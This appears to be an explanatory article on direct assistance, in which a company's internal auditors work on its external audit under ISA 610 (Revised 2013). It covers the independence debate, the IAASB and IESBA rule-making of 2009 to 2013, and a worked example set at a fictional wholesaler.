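# Direct assistance: using a company's internal auditors as staff on its external audit

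## What direct assistance is and why independence makes it contentious

In direct assistance, a company's own internal auditors carry out part of its external audit. The external auditor, an outside firm or official who gives an opinion on the company's financial statements, directs and supervises the internal auditors and reviews their work. The international auditing standard has allowed this within limits since its 2013 revision, but the United Kingdom and Australia prohibit it. The practice is contentious because an external auditor must be independent of the company, and an employee of the company cannot be.

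### One test, done two ways

Suppose a manufacturer requires a manager to approve every supplier invoice above $10,000 before the company pays it. Auditors call such a rule a control, a routine check that keeps errors and fraud out of the accounts. The external auditor wants to know whether staff followed the rule all year.

Using the work of the internal audit function means relying on tests that the company's internal auditors have already done for the company's own purposes. For example, they might pick forty invoices in June, check each one for the manager's approval, and report the result to the board. In the autumn the external auditor reads the report and the files behind it, checking whether the internal auditors planned and documented the test properly and whether their conclusion follows from what they found. The external auditor also repeats some of the work on the same or similar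 invoices. If the June test holds up, it can replace part of the testing that the external auditor would otherwise have done.

In the other version, nobody has tested the rule. The external auditor chooses forty invoices, gives the list to an internal auditor and explains what counts as a valid approval. The internal auditor does the test and returns the working papers. The external auditor then reviews them and checks some of the results against the original invoices. This arrangement is called direct assistance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt or adapt, defines it in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) as internal auditors carrying out audit procedures under the external auditor's direction, supervision and review.

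The two tests could cover the same invoices. In June, the internal auditors were doing their own job, and the external auditor reviewed their work sceptically afterwards. Under direct assistance, the test belongs to the external audit from the start, and the internal auditor works on it as extra staff. Most of the argument is that direct assistance is the more worrying arrangement, even though the external auditor controls the test throughout.

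### Whom each auditor answers to

An external auditor gives an opinion on whether a company has prepared its financial statements, in all material respects, according to the accounting rules that apply to it. "Material" means large enough to change the decisions of someone who uses the accounts. These users are mostly outsiders, such as investors and lenders, who cannot inspect the company's invoices themselves and so rely on the opinion of someone who has. The external auditor discusses the audit with the company's board or its audit committee, but the opinion is for the people who read the accounts. Under ISA 610, the external auditor is solely responsible for that opinion, however much the internal auditors help.

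Internal auditors work for the company, evaluating and trying to improve its governance, risk management and internal controls. Some companies hire an outside provider to do all or part of this work. The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, set out the usual reporting lines. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board, which authorises their appointment and removal, and often reports to a member of management, preferably the chief executive, for administrative purposes. Reporting to the board is meant to prevent managers from suppressing findings about their own departments, but both reporting lines remain inside the company.

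### Objectivity without independence

The IAASB uses "objectivity" to mean the ability to do a task without letting bias, conflict of interest or the undue influence of others override professional judgment. Independence is freedom from ties to the audited company, and it has two parts. The definitions come from the code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), the IAASB's sister board. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body, reprints the code for its members in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026).

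Independence of mind, often called independence in fact, means being able to reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. An external auditor whose brother is the client's finance director might judge the accounts honestly, but an outsider who knew about the relationship would have good reason to doubt it. The auditor would then lack independence in appearance, even if independent in fact.

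The internal auditor with the list of forty invoices has never worked in the payments department and has no relatives there. Her head of department answers to the audit committee, and she belongs to a professional body whose rules oblige her to be objective. The IAASB tells external auditors to look at facts like these, and she does well on all of them. She may report every missing approval she finds.

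She is still not independent. The company pays her salary and decides whether to promote her, and she could lose her job if the accounts alarm its lenders. The IAASB accepts that neither the internal audit function nor its staff are independent of the company in the way an external auditor must be. Its list of possible threats to an internal auditor's objectivity includes significant financial interests in the company, but excludes pay on the same terms as other employees at a similar level. An ordinary salary therefore does not count against her objectivity, though it is a large part of why she lacks independence.

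Internal auditors also describe themselves as independent, which causes some confusion. The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the internal audit function's ability to do its work without bias. This concerns the function's position within the company. An internal audit function can be free of interference from the managers it checks and still belong entirely to the company whose accounts the external auditor is examining. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for the United Kingdom and Ireland, warns in *Independence and Objectivity*, its guidance on the same standards, that internal auditors who are objective but lack independence may face undue influence from management or others. The warning is about internal audit's own work, but it applies at least as strongly when the same people test figures for the external auditor.

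### Threats and safeguards

Accountants analyse these problems as threats, meaning circumstances that could compromise objectivity or independence. The code has five types, and four of them bear most directly on an internal auditor lent to the external audit:

- A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest could sway the auditor, as when an internal auditor whose bonus depends on profit tests whether the company recorded its sales in the right year.
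- A self-review threat is the danger that people will not check their own earlier work critically, as when the internal auditor who approved of the invoice control in June has to test it again in November.
- A familiarity threat comes from a long or close relationship, as when an internal auditor accepts an explanation from a colleague of ten years that a stranger would have checked.
- An intimidation threat comes from pressure, real or perceived, as when an internal auditor expects to lose the job for disputing how the finance director wants to report a loss.

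The fifth threat, advocacy, is that an accountant will promote a client's or employer's position to the point that it compromises the accountant's objectivity. One circumstance can create several threats.

A safeguard is an action that reduces a threat to a level that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably find acceptable. If no safeguard is enough, the accountant must remove the circumstance that creates the threat or decline the work. The IAASB applies the same reasoning to direct assistance, and it bars internal auditors from certain tasks because no safeguard would make their doing them acceptable.

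External auditors face threats to their independence too, partly because the client usually negotiates and pays the audit fee. Under the code that ACCA reprints, this arrangement creates a self-interest threat and might create an intimidation threat, although people who use financial statements generally accept it. In the code, an "independent" firm is one that has complied with the independence rules, so a firm can be independent and still have ties to its client. Defenders of direct assistance can reasonably point to this. But the code also treats the threat as more serious when one client supplies a large share of a firm's total fees, and an internal auditor on a company's payroll usually depends on that company for an entire salary.

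### The engagement team

The independence rules must specify whom they bind. A central group is the engagement team, meaning the partners and staff who perform the audit and most other people who carry out audit procedures on it. People belong to the team because of the work they do, whichever firm employs them. For example, an accountant at a separate foreign firm who audits a subsidiary for the group audit is on the group's engagement team.

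An internal auditor giving direct assistance carries out audit procedures on the external auditor's instructions, much as a junior member of the audit firm would. Members of the engagement team must be independent of the client, and she is the client's employee. If giving direct assistance makes her a member of the team, she breaches the independence rule as soon as she starts, and supervision cannot cure the breach. Direct assistance can comply with the code only if she is outside the team.

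IESBA's current definition of the engagement team excludes internal auditors who provide direct assistance, along with external experts such as valuers. When the board consulted on the change, some people objected that the wording did not match the facts. According to IESBA's *Basis for Conclusions* (2013), one respondent thought it conceptually inappropriate to exclude internal auditors whose work would get the same direction, supervision and review as that of ordinary team members. In ISA 610, however, the IAASB expects the external auditor's oversight of internal auditors to be different in kind and generally more extensive, because they are not independent.

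The same problem explains why direct assistance drew more suspicion than using the work of the internal audit function. Respondents who accepted direct assistance generally wanted it allowed in narrower circumstances, partly because they worried that internal auditors would in effect join the engagement team. The internal auditors who tested invoices in June for their own report were not working as part of that team. But another respondent told IESBA that relying on internal audit's reports has a similar effect on the external auditor's work, and suggested the same safeguards for both. This objection has some merit, since the company also employed the people who did the June test.

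### Why the practice has users, and why others reject it

Direct assistance is attractive because internal auditors are already on site, know the company's systems and industry, and may cost less per hour than an audit firm's staff. One of IESBA's respondents feared that companies would push external auditors into using direct assistance to reduce the audit fee. Direct assistance mainly adds labour, since an external auditor can get much of the internal auditors' knowledge by questioning them and reading their reports, without giving them any external audit work.

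Supporters say the risk is manageable because the external auditor keeps the important judgments, gives internal auditors only suitable tasks, supervises them more closely than ordinary staff, and checks some of their work against the underlying evidence. When the IAASB (2013) announced its standard, Arnold Schilder, then its chairman, argued that the standard's conditions, limits and safeguards would confine direct assistance to appropriate circumstances. Supporters also argued that, because auditors in a number of countries were already using direct assistance, explicit rules were better than none.

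Opponents say that a person paid by the company should not perform any part of its independent audit. Some told IESBA that direct assistance creates a conflict of interest that is difficult or impossible to eliminate, and that nobody had shown how permitting it served the public. When the UK's auditing standard-setter, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC, 2013), announced its ban, board member Nick Land said that direct assistance involves "agreeing lower independence standards for some members of the audit engagement team". Land counted internal auditors as members of the team, although IESBA's definition does not include them. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB (2013), also said that it prohibited direct assistance to preserve auditor independence.

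Both sides agree that internal auditors are not independent. They disagree about whether everyone who gathers the evidence must be independent, or only the person who designs the tests, reviews them and signs the opinion. The comments that IESBA summarised do not settle this, because they include no example of an audit that failed because of direct assistance and no measured improvement in audits that used it.

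Supervision addresses worries about independence in fact better than worries about independence in appearance. An external auditor who rechecks the invoices has a fair chance of catching a careless or biased test. Appearance depends on what outsiders think, and even the IAASB warns that excessive direct assistance may affect perceptions of the audit's independence. ACCA's *Can internal auditors be used to provide direct assistance* repeats the warning. Whether supervision reassures outsiders depends partly on who they are. The code's reasonable and informed third party knows the relevant facts, including how closely the external auditor supervised the work, and might be satisfied. Land was talking about shareholders, who generally expect external auditors "to be seen to be free from threats to their independence". ISA 610 requires the external auditor to tell the board how much direct assistance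 is planned, but not to tell the shareholders.

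## How the international boards decided to allow it, 2009 to 2013

Until 2013, the international auditing standard ISA 610 left it unclear whether external auditors could use direct assistance. Its substance dated from 1994, although the IAASB had redrafted it in 2008, and it mentioned the practice only to exclude it from its scope. An auditor could read that as disapproval or as leaving the matter to national rules. A number of countries allowed direct assistance, and it was common in many places, but other countries prohibited it. Between 2009 and 2013, the IAASB revised the standard to permit direct assistance under certain conditions, and IESBA rewrote a definition in its code of ethics so that the permission would not contradict the independence rules.

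### Two boards and one problem

The IAASB sets standards for how auditors carry out an audit, and IESBA's code sets out who must be independent. Direct assistance concerned both boards because the IAASB could tell auditors how to supervise internal auditors but could not exempt anyone from the code. The International Federation of Accountants, an association of national accountancy bodies, supports both boards. The Public Interest Oversight Board must confirm that the IAASB followed its procedures before a new standard can be published. National law takes precedence over the standards.

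The IAASB approved the project in March 2009, according to its history of the revision, *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*. Most of the project concerned the work that internal auditors do for their own company. On that subject, some people had complained to the board that external auditors made too little use of what internal auditors knew, and others that external auditors relied on them too much. Whether to cover direct assistance was one of four main issues in the project proposal. The board discussed it at three more meetings and published a draft standard in July 2010. Representatives of internal auditors, government audit offices and IESBA took part in the drafting.

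The IAASB explained its reasoning in *Proposed International Standards on Auditing* (2010). It thought that leaving its intentions unclear was not in the public interest. It accepted that direct assistance could threaten the external auditor's independence, in fact or in perception. But it believed that the external auditor could confine the practice to suitable areas and deal with the risks to audit quality by directing, supervising and reviewing the work. The draft neither required nor encouraged direct assistance, so an auditor in a country that prohibited it could still comply with the international standard.

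The IAASB was also trying out impact analyses, and it attached one to the draft. The board expected direct assistance to reduce external auditors' work and increase internal auditors' work. It had a seven-point scale for the size of each effect, from a large decrease to a large increase, but decided that an overall rating would not be meaningful because so much depended on the individual audit. The entry on independence named both actual and perceived threats, but the board predicted only that its safeguards should reduce "actual threats to an acceptable level".

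The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), whose members rely on audited accounts when they oversee banks, welcomed clearer rules in its letter *Proposed International Standards on Auditing 315 (revised)* (2010). But it would not encourage direct assistance, because the practice might make external auditors look less independent to the public. If the IAASB insisted on allowing it, the committee wanted it only in areas of low inherent risk that needed little or no judgment. It also asked the board to state when auditors could use direct assistance rather than when they could not. Other respondents were more comfortable with the draft, including the AUASB (2010), which supported the proposed requirements on choosing and supervising the work but later banned the practice in Australia.

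### From the auditing standard to the ethics code

Many respondents accepted that the standard should cover direct assistance, since auditors in some countries were already using it. But a number of them saw a conflict with the code, because internal auditors would in effect join an engagement team that had to be independent of the client. The European federation of accountancy bodies (FEE) later wrote that it had already advised the IAASB in November 2010 to resolve this by stating, as part of a definition, that internal audit staff were not members of the team (FEE, 2012).

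IESBA set up a task force, which led to changes in both the auditing standard and the code. At IESBA's suggestion, the IAASB added a requirement to the standard that external auditors tell those charged with governance, usually the company's board or audit committee, how much direct assistance was planned and for what. They also had to reach a mutual understanding with them that it was not excessive. This partly reversed the IAASB's position. In 2010 it had chosen not to make external auditors defend the decision to the company's board, because it feared that companies would press them to use internal auditors to save money. Now the company's board was to act as a check on overuse. An audit committee that takes audit quality seriously might do this well, but one that wants a smaller audit fee has a reason to accept a great deal of direct assistance.

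The revised wording also partly met the banking supervisors' request. It barred internal auditors from making significant judgments, and from work on higher risks of material misstatement if that work needed more than limited judgment. The supervisors had wanted internal auditors limited to work that involved both low risk and low judgment, but the IAASB still allowed them to do some routine work in higher-risk areas.

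IESBA concluded that, under its code, internal auditors had never belonged to the engagement team. IESBA's *Proposed Change to the Definition of "Engagement Team"* (2012) explained that the team consisted of the audit firm's partners and staff and any other individuals the firm engaged, which did not include internal auditors giving direct assistance. Because several respondents had read the definition differently, IESBA proposed to exclude internal auditors explicitly. When IESBA (2012) announced the consultation on 28 February, its chair, Ken Dakdduk, presented the change as a way to remove "the perception that the Code and the ISA are in conflict".

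By then the IAASB had settled its own wording. At its December 2011 meeting, it agreed to withhold the part on direct assistance until IESBA had decided the ethical question (IAASB, 2011). In March 2012 it released the rest of the revised ISA 610 so that the stronger rules on using internal audit's own work would not be delayed.

### Who supported the new definition

IESBA's consultation closed on 31 May 2012 with 46 responses. Jackson (2012), in *Definition of Engagement Team*, sorted them for the board's October meeting:

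| Respondents | Supportive | Some concerns | Not supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional accountancy bodies belonging to the international federation | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Audit firms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulators and public authorities | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other professional organisations | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals and others | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 4 | 5 |

IESBA described this as overwhelming support, and by number of letters it was, but only one of the four regulators and public authorities supported the change without reservations. Eleven European audit regulators jointly sent one of the two opposing letters, which counted as a single response. They represented the Czech Republic, France, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland. Spain's accounting and auditing regulator, ICAC, sent the other opposing letter. The International Organization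 of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together securities regulators, had concerns.

All six audit firms that replied were in favour: BDO, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, Grant Thornton, KPMG and PwC. According to the IAASB's impact analysis, direct assistance would reduce their work. That is a reason not to give all 46 letters equal weight, though the firms could still be right. Some public bodies also disagreed with the regulators. The United States Government Accountability Office (GAO) supported the change in its *Proposed Change to the Definition of "Engagement Team"* (2012), as did the United Kingdom's National Audit Office, though Jackson listed both under other professional organisations. Both offices carry out audits themselves. Broadly, people who perform audits or represent auditors liked the proposal better than people who inspect audits. The main exception was Germany, where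 the institute of auditors (IDW) and the chamber of auditors (Wirtschaftsprüferkammer) both opposed it.

### The objections and the boards' replies

Four respondents thought direct assistance was incompatible with independence in principle: the group of eleven regulators, ICAC and the two German bodies. ICAC made the complaint about a conflict of interest. The boards did not dispute that internal auditors lack independence. According to IESBA's *Basis for Conclusions*, the staff's account of the decision, they replied, as the IAASB had in 2010, that adequate direction, supervision and review could contain the risks. Most respondents agreed, and thought the safeguards in the revised standard were strong enough to protect the external auditor's objectivity.

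The eleven regulators also pointed out that internal auditors' competence and objectivity are less regulated than those of external auditors. IESBA did not answer this point separately. The December 2011 wording required the external auditor to turn away any internal auditor who lacked competence for the task or whose objectivity was under significant threat. The company had to agree in writing not to interfere, and the internal auditors had to agree to report any threat to their objectivity. These measures replace public regulation with a private assessment by the audit firm, which may work well when the firm is careful. Elsewhere in its reply, IESBA declined to write guidance for internal auditors because its code does not apply to them. That was a sensible reason, but it also supports the regulators' point about weaker regulation.

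The eleven regulators also worried that companies would push for direct assistance to cut the audit fee. The IAASB had anticipated this in its 2010 draft, which let the external auditor alone make the decision, without needing the company's approval. An auditor can cite this rule when refusing, but the company can still raise the matter when it negotiates the fee, and a firm that refuses may worry about losing the client. Another respondent, who supported the new definition, was concerned that external auditors might use internal auditors more often to complete their work, whether or not a client pushed them to.

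A few respondents saw no public interest case for explicitly permitting direct assistance. The boards answered that leaving the matter ambiguous would not serve the public interest. This is a good argument for making a decision, but a ban would also have ended the ambiguity. The IAASB's better argument was that auditors in many countries already used direct assistance, and that an international standard could limit them without overriding any national ban. The strength of this argument depends on the country. The new standard would probably restrain auditors who were already using direct assistance under loose rules, but it might encourage some to start in countries with no settled practice.

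The eleven regulators called it conceptually inappropriate for the definition to exclude people who were supervised like ordinary team members. IOSCO asked whether IESBA had considered that internal auditors giving direct assistance performed the same function as team members. IESBA answered that team members have an employment contract or another contractual arrangement with the audit firm, and the client's internal auditors do not.

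The IDW thought this reasoning would create a loophole. If the independence rules covered only people whom the audit firm engages directly, a firm could hire staff through another organisation, have them carry out audit procedures and claim that the rules did not apply to them. IESBA replied that it had not intended this reading and that no other respondent had taken this view, and it left the wording unchanged. The IDW also worried that when an audit firm provides internal audit services to a client, the firm's staff might escape the independence rules by counting as part of the client's internal audit function. IESBA thought this unlikely in practice, because the self-review threat would generally keep such staff off the external audit.

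Some supporters wanted a broader exclusion, and ACCA suggested extending it to other employees of the company who do similar work under a different title. IESBA refused because an internal audit function follows a systematic and disciplined approach with its own quality control. Checks by employees outside such a function are part of the controls that the external auditor has to test. The exclusion therefore would not cover a payments clerk, even if the external auditor supervised the work carefully.

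### Proposals for tighter limits

One respondent proposed four restrictions. IESBA did not name the respondent, but it was probably IOSCO, because the proposal's wording closely follows IOSCO's comment about safeguards.

The most demanding proposal was compulsory reperformance. The external auditor would independently repeat procedures in each area where internal auditors had worked, and would have to find minimal variation between the two sets of results. If an internal auditor had tested forty invoices for a manager's approval, the external auditor would repeat at least some of the tests and compare the answers. The IAASB required only that the external auditor's review include checking back to the underlying evidence for some of the internal auditors' work. For invoices, the two requirements could be much alike, because checking an approval against the original document is nearly the same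 as repeating the test. But the proposal covered every area and set a standard for the results, while the IAASB left the external auditor to decide how much to check. Reperformance in every area would have caught more errors, but it would also have used up much of the time that direct assistance was meant to save.

The respondent also wanted to stop internal auditors' work from making up a significant portion of the whole audit. The published standard is softer, requiring the external auditor to consider whether direct assistance and other uses of internal audit's work, taken together, would still leave the external auditor sufficiently involved. The other two proposals would have barred external auditors from relying on internal audit's own work in matters of high risk or high judgment, and from using that work at all if there were significant threats to its objectivity beyond employment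 by the client. Under the second, employment alone would not be a reason to reject the work, a concession the eleven regulators refused to make for direct assistance.

A respondent asked IESBA to consider whether to allow direct assistance at public interest entities (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) and, if so, what extra safeguards to require, such as having internal audit report directly to the audit committee. IESBA's code already has stricter independence rules for auditors of these entities. Banning direct assistance there would have ended much of the practice. The IAASB had observed that small and medium-sized companies typically have no separate internal audit function, so direct assistance is used mostly at large companies, many of which are public interest entities.

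IESBA added no special rule to its code. It agreed with the IAASB that the threats and safeguards should all be in ISA 610, where auditors would apply them during their work, rather than in two places. It also thought that detailed guidance in the code would wrongly suggest that direct assistance was a core part of an external audit. These are reasonable grounds for keeping the rules in one document, but they do not explain why the rules should be the same for a listed bank as for a private manufacturer.

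### The new definition and its footnote

Before the final vote, leaders of the two boards' task forces met representatives of one regulatory respondent to discuss its concerns, and IESBA consulted its advisory group. On 31 January 2013 IESBA approved the new definition by 16 votes to 0, with two members absent. The definition excluded from the engagement team "individuals within the client's internal audit function who provide direct assistance", but only "when the external auditor complies with the requirements of ISA 610 (Revised 2013)". The 2012 draft had referred to direct assistance "in accordance with ISA 610", and the final wording makes it clearer that the exclusion depends on the external auditor's conduct.

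IESBA attached a footnote to the definition, saying that ISA 610 limits direct assistance and that laws or regulations may prohibit it, so auditors may use it only where it is permitted. This adds almost nothing to the rules, because the introduction to ISA 610 already made the same points. IESBA included the footnote because a respondent had asked it to make clear that it was helping auditors in places where direct assistance is allowed, without implying that the practice is appropriate. In the IAASB's *Using the Work of Internal Auditors (Including Direct Assistance)* (2013), a paper for the meeting that approved the standard, the staff called the footnote "critical to the definition being acceptable to the IESBA". The IAASB copied the definition and footnote into two of its own standards on audit quality.

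### Whether redefining the team answers the objection

The new definition ended the apparent contradiction between the two sets of rules. An external auditor who followed ISA 610 no longer had to worry that using an internal auditor would automatically breach the code. But the internal auditor still depended on the company for a salary and would test the same invoices in the same way. The Wirtschaftsprüferkammer had made this point in its comment letter to IESBA, *Stellungnahme* (2012). It would accept the definition as a useful clarification if ISA 610 left out direct assistance. Otherwise, it wrote, the change would do nothing to reduce the effect of direct assistance on the external auditor's independence and objectivity, and would serve only as "the ethical legitimation" for the practice.

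IESBA's 2012 proposal supports this criticism, because it stated that direct assistance that did not comply with ISA 610 would impair the audit firm's independence. Suppose an internal auditor at each of two companies tests forty invoices for the external audit. One external auditor checks some of the results against the original invoices, as the standard requires, and the other checks none. Both internal auditors are equally dependent on their employers, yet only the second audit firm has an independence problem. The definition takes effect only if the safeguards have been followed, so it gives no reason beyond those safeguards to think that direct assistance is safe.

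A defender of IESBA could reply that the code has never required independence from everyone who contributes to an audit. Its definition of the engagement team also excludes external experts such as valuers, whose estimate of a property portfolio may affect the accounts far more than forty invoices. This is a fair precedent for excluding people and relying on the auditor's assessment of them, but not a close one, because the audit firm engages the valuer, while the internal auditor works for the company under audit.

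The condition does strengthen the safeguards in one respect. A firm that supervises internal auditors badly risks breaking the independence rules as well as an auditing standard, so it has a stronger reason to supervise them properly. FEE and the Danish and Spanish auditors' institutes had wanted IESBA to delete the reference to ISA 610, so that internal auditors would be outside the team whatever the external auditor did. A firm that supervised them badly would then have broken only the auditing standard. IESBA kept the reference because it pointed auditors to the conditions and safeguards.

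It is less clear how the firm's independence would be breached. IESBA had argued that internal auditors were never in the team because the audit firm does not engage them. If so, a firm that ignores ISA 610 loses the benefit of the exclusion, but the internal auditor still falls outside the main part of the definition, and it is hard to see which independence rule the firm has broken. If the firm's independence does suffer, as IESBA said it would, then internal auditors must be able to belong to the team, as the critics had argued. One respondent had suggested adding a sentence to the code to forbid any direct assistance that did not comply with ISA 610, which would have removed the difficulty. IESBA declined, saying that the section proposed for the sentence dealt with objectivity and not with independence more broadly.

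### Approval and publication

The IAASB met in Brussels from 12 to 14 February 2013 to approve the complete standard. It had made some changes in December 2012 after the responses to IESBA's consultation, but the members handling the project saw no need to consult again because they considered the changes fine-tuning. The IAASB had last asked the public in 2010 whether its standard should cover direct assistance, so opponents who wrote in 2012 had to make their case in IESBA's consultation, which was about a definition.

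In a paper for its own February meeting, the AUASB (2013) suggested that the IAASB's combination of limits and safeguards had enabled stakeholders to agree, after long discussions that included IOSCO and the European audit inspectors. The same paper reported that the United Kingdom's FRC had since dropped its earlier support for the proposals. On 12 February, the day the Brussels meeting began, the FRC announced that it no longer thought direct assistance could be justified.

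The IAASB approved the standard at that meeting and published it on 19 March 2013, the same day IESBA released its new definition. The rules on using internal audit's own work applied to audits of financial periods ending on or after 15 December 2013. The rules on direct assistance and the new definition took effect a year later, though auditors could adopt the definition sooner.

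## What ISA 610 requires, worked through on one audit

The direct assistance rules that the IAASB approved in 2013 roughly follow the order of the external auditor's work, from checking that the law allows the practice to filing the papers. They are easier to understand when applied to a single audit.

Tarn Supplies is a fictional building materials wholesaler whose financial year ends on 31 December. Its customers owe it $24 million. Several are builders in financial trouble, so the external auditor, Marsh, has assessed a higher risk that the accounts overstate how much of that money Tarn will collect.

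Tarn uses an ageing report, which sorts unpaid invoices by how late they are, to estimate its losses from bad debts. It sets aside 1% of the value of invoices that are not yet overdue, 5% of those up to 90 days late and 40% of anything later. The total is the bad-debt provision, which reduces profit. An invoice in the wrong age band therefore makes both the provision and profit wrong. If a $150,000 invoice is more than 90 days late but the report shows it as not yet overdue, Tarn sets aside $1,500 instead of $60,000.

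Marsh has picked 120 invoices from the report. For each one, somebody has to find the original invoice and delivery note, work out the due date from the customer's payment terms, and compare the answer with the report. At ten minutes an invoice, that is 20 hours of dull work, and Marsh would like Tarn's internal auditors to do it.

### Whether the law allows it

Marsh starts by checking whether law or regulation prohibits direct assistance. If so, the other rules on it don't apply, and she gives the work to her own staff.

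Whether direct assistance is allowed depends on the country. The FRC prohibits it in audits under the United Kingdom's standards, while IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, decided to permit it. If a group has foreign subsidiaries and the group auditor's country bans direct assistance, the group auditor must also consider whether the ban applies to the component auditors, who audit the subsidiaries, and tell them if it does. Australia's ban does apply to them. Tarn has no subsidiaries and operates in a country that permits direct assistance, so Marsh can go on.

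### Who counts as an internal auditor

Tarn's credit controllers, who chase late payments, know the ageing report best. If the finance director offers Marsh two of them for the week, she cannot use them for direct assistance, however honest they are, because they are not internal auditors.

Under ISA 610, an internal audit function must be objective and competent, and work in a systematic and disciplined way, with its own quality control. People with operational or managerial duties outside that function ordinarily face threats to their objectivity that prevent the external auditor from treating them as part of it. A credit controller who checks the ageing report every month is operating one of the company's controls. Marsh can test that control, for example by looking at whether he did the check each month and corrected the errors he found, but she cannot count his check as audit work. He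 can still fetch invoices for her, as employees do on any audit, because he is only finding the documents, not testing them.

Similarly, if the owner of a small firm looks through the ageing report every Friday, that may be a useful control, but the IAASB does not regard it as equivalent to internal audit.

Whether a team qualifies as an internal audit function depends on its reporting line, duties and working methods, not its name. A "business assurance" team might qualify if it reports to the audit committee, plans its work, keeps proper files and has no operational duties. An outside firm that Tarn hires to do its internal audits might also qualify. If a department called "internal audit" also approved customers' credit limits, Marsh would have to weigh that conflicting responsibility against it.

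### Vetting each person

External auditors must evaluate the whole internal audit function when they rely on reports it wrote for the company, but for direct assistance they evaluate the individuals who will do the work. Marsh must consider each person's competence and any threats to their objectivity, and she must ask them about interests and relationships that might create such threats. She may not use anyone whose objectivity is under significant threat, however competent, or anyone who lacks the competence for the proposed work.

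Of Tarn's three internal auditors, Bell has the most experience with receivables, but she worked in credit control until September. Many of the 120 invoices date from before then, so she may have entered the due dates herself or agreed to give a customer more time. Her old manager would also have to answer for any errors she found. The guidance in ISA 610 lists association with the department being audited as a possible threat to objectivity, along with family and personal relationships with people who work there. Marsh decides that the threat is significant and does not use Bell for this task. Bell could still help Marsh observe the stock count at a warehouse, where she has no such history.

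Craig has never worked in credit control, but he receives a bonus if Tarn reaches its profit target. A smaller bad-debt provision would make that more likely. Everyone at his grade has the same bonus, so it falls under the guidance's exception for ordinary pay. But the guidance lists only factors that may be relevant, so Marsh could still count the bonus as a threat. She decides it is too small to be a significant one. If Craig held Tarn shares worth a year's salary, she would probably decide otherwise.

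Dunn came to internal audit from computer security and has never tested receivables. That might rule him out of more complicated work, but he only needs to be competent for the task Marsh gives him, and he can learn in half an hour how to work out a due date.

Marsh can also draw on the Chartered IIA's guidance for internal auditors, which recommends moving them between areas to prevent familiarity threats. Craig has reviewed credit control only once, in June, when he tested whether sales staff respected customers' credit limits. Marsh accepts Craig and Dunn.

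### Work that internal auditors may not do

Paragraph 30 bars four kinds of work:

- Internal auditors may not perform procedures that involve significant judgments in the audit. These include assessing the risks of material misstatement, deciding whether the auditors have done enough testing, and evaluating significant accounting estimates.
- Where the risk of material misstatement is higher, they may not perform procedures that need more than limited judgment.
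- They may not work on matters in which they have been involved and on which internal audit has reported, or will report, to management or the board. Craig could not retest the credit limits for Marsh, because his department gave the audit committee his findings in June.
- They may not take part in the external auditor's decisions about internal audit itself, such as whether Craig is objective enough to help.

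The rule on higher-risk areas determines most of how the work is divided at Tarn, and the guidance gives a very similar example. Where the valuation of receivables is a higher risk, the external auditor could assign an internal auditor to check the accuracy of the ageing. The external auditor has to evaluate whether the provision is adequate, because that would need more than limited judgment.

The ageing check usually has a right answer that anyone can find in the documents, but the provision requires judgement. Marsh has to decide whether 40% is enough for builders who may go bankrupt in the spring, and consider how optimistic Tarn's managers have been in earlier years. An employee who wanted to please the finance director could bias that judgement without writing anything plainly false, and a reviewer would struggle to prove it.

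Even the ageing check can require judgment. Suppose Tarn cancelled an invoice from March and issued a new one for the same goods in November. It may have been correcting a mistake or making an old debt look recent. Marsh therefore tells Craig and Dunn to compare every invoice date with the delivery note, and to bring her any invoice that Tarn has cancelled or reissued. Her instructions limit the judgment involved in their part of the work.

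Internal auditors giving direct assistance also should not join the external auditors' discussions of fraud risks, although Marsh can question them about fraud as she would others at Tarn. They should not decide on unannounced tests either, because an internal auditor who knew which branch Marsh planned to visit could warn its manager.

Auditors of receivables often write to customers to ask how much they owe. Marsh has to keep control of these letters and evaluate the replies herself. If a builder replies that it owes $60,000 but Tarn's books show $85,000, Dunn may gather the delivery notes and credit notes related to the difference, and Marsh decides whether they explain it.

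### Telling the audit committee and staying involved

When Marsh presents the audit's planned scope and timing to Tarn's audit committee, she has to seek its agreement that her use of direct assistance is not excessive. She tells the committee that Craig and Dunn will spend about 20 hours checking the ageing, in an audit she expects to take 900 hours, and that her own staff will test the provision. The committee agrees.

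ISA 610 sets no maximum number or percentage of hours and does not specify what happens if the committee objects. Since the two sides have to reach a mutual understanding, Marsh would presumably have to persuade the committee or cut back her plan.

Marsh must also evaluate whether she would still be sufficiently involved in the audit, counting any use of internal audit's own work. She plans to rely on Craig's June tests of credit limits as well as the ageing check. Together they are a small part of the whole audit but a large part of the routine testing of receivables. She concludes that her involvement is sufficient because her own staff will handle the letters to customers and the provision, where the largest errors are likely to be.

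This evaluation covers the audit as a whole, so an external auditor could concentrate the company's internal auditors in one area and still pass it, provided the work there met the other rules. Marsh might reasonably evaluate receivables separately, although ISA 610 does not require her to.

### Two written agreements

Before the work starts, an authorised representative of Tarn must agree in writing that the internal auditors may follow Marsh's instructions and that the company will not intervene in the work they do for her. Craig and Dunn must also agree in writing to keep the matters she specifies confidential and to tell her of any threat to their objectivity.

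Confidentiality matters because anyone in credit control who learned which 120 invoices Marsh had chosen could tidy up the files before they were tested. Marsh may also want Craig and Dunn to keep their findings from their own head of department until she has seen them. Their promise to report threats to their objectivity applies throughout the work, so Craig has to tell Marsh if the credit manager offers him a job halfway through.

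ISA 610 does not specify who signs for the company. The finance director may have the authority, but the provision being audited is largely the finance director's own estimate. Marsh would get a more useful promise from the chair of the audit committee, who can restrain the finance director if necessary.

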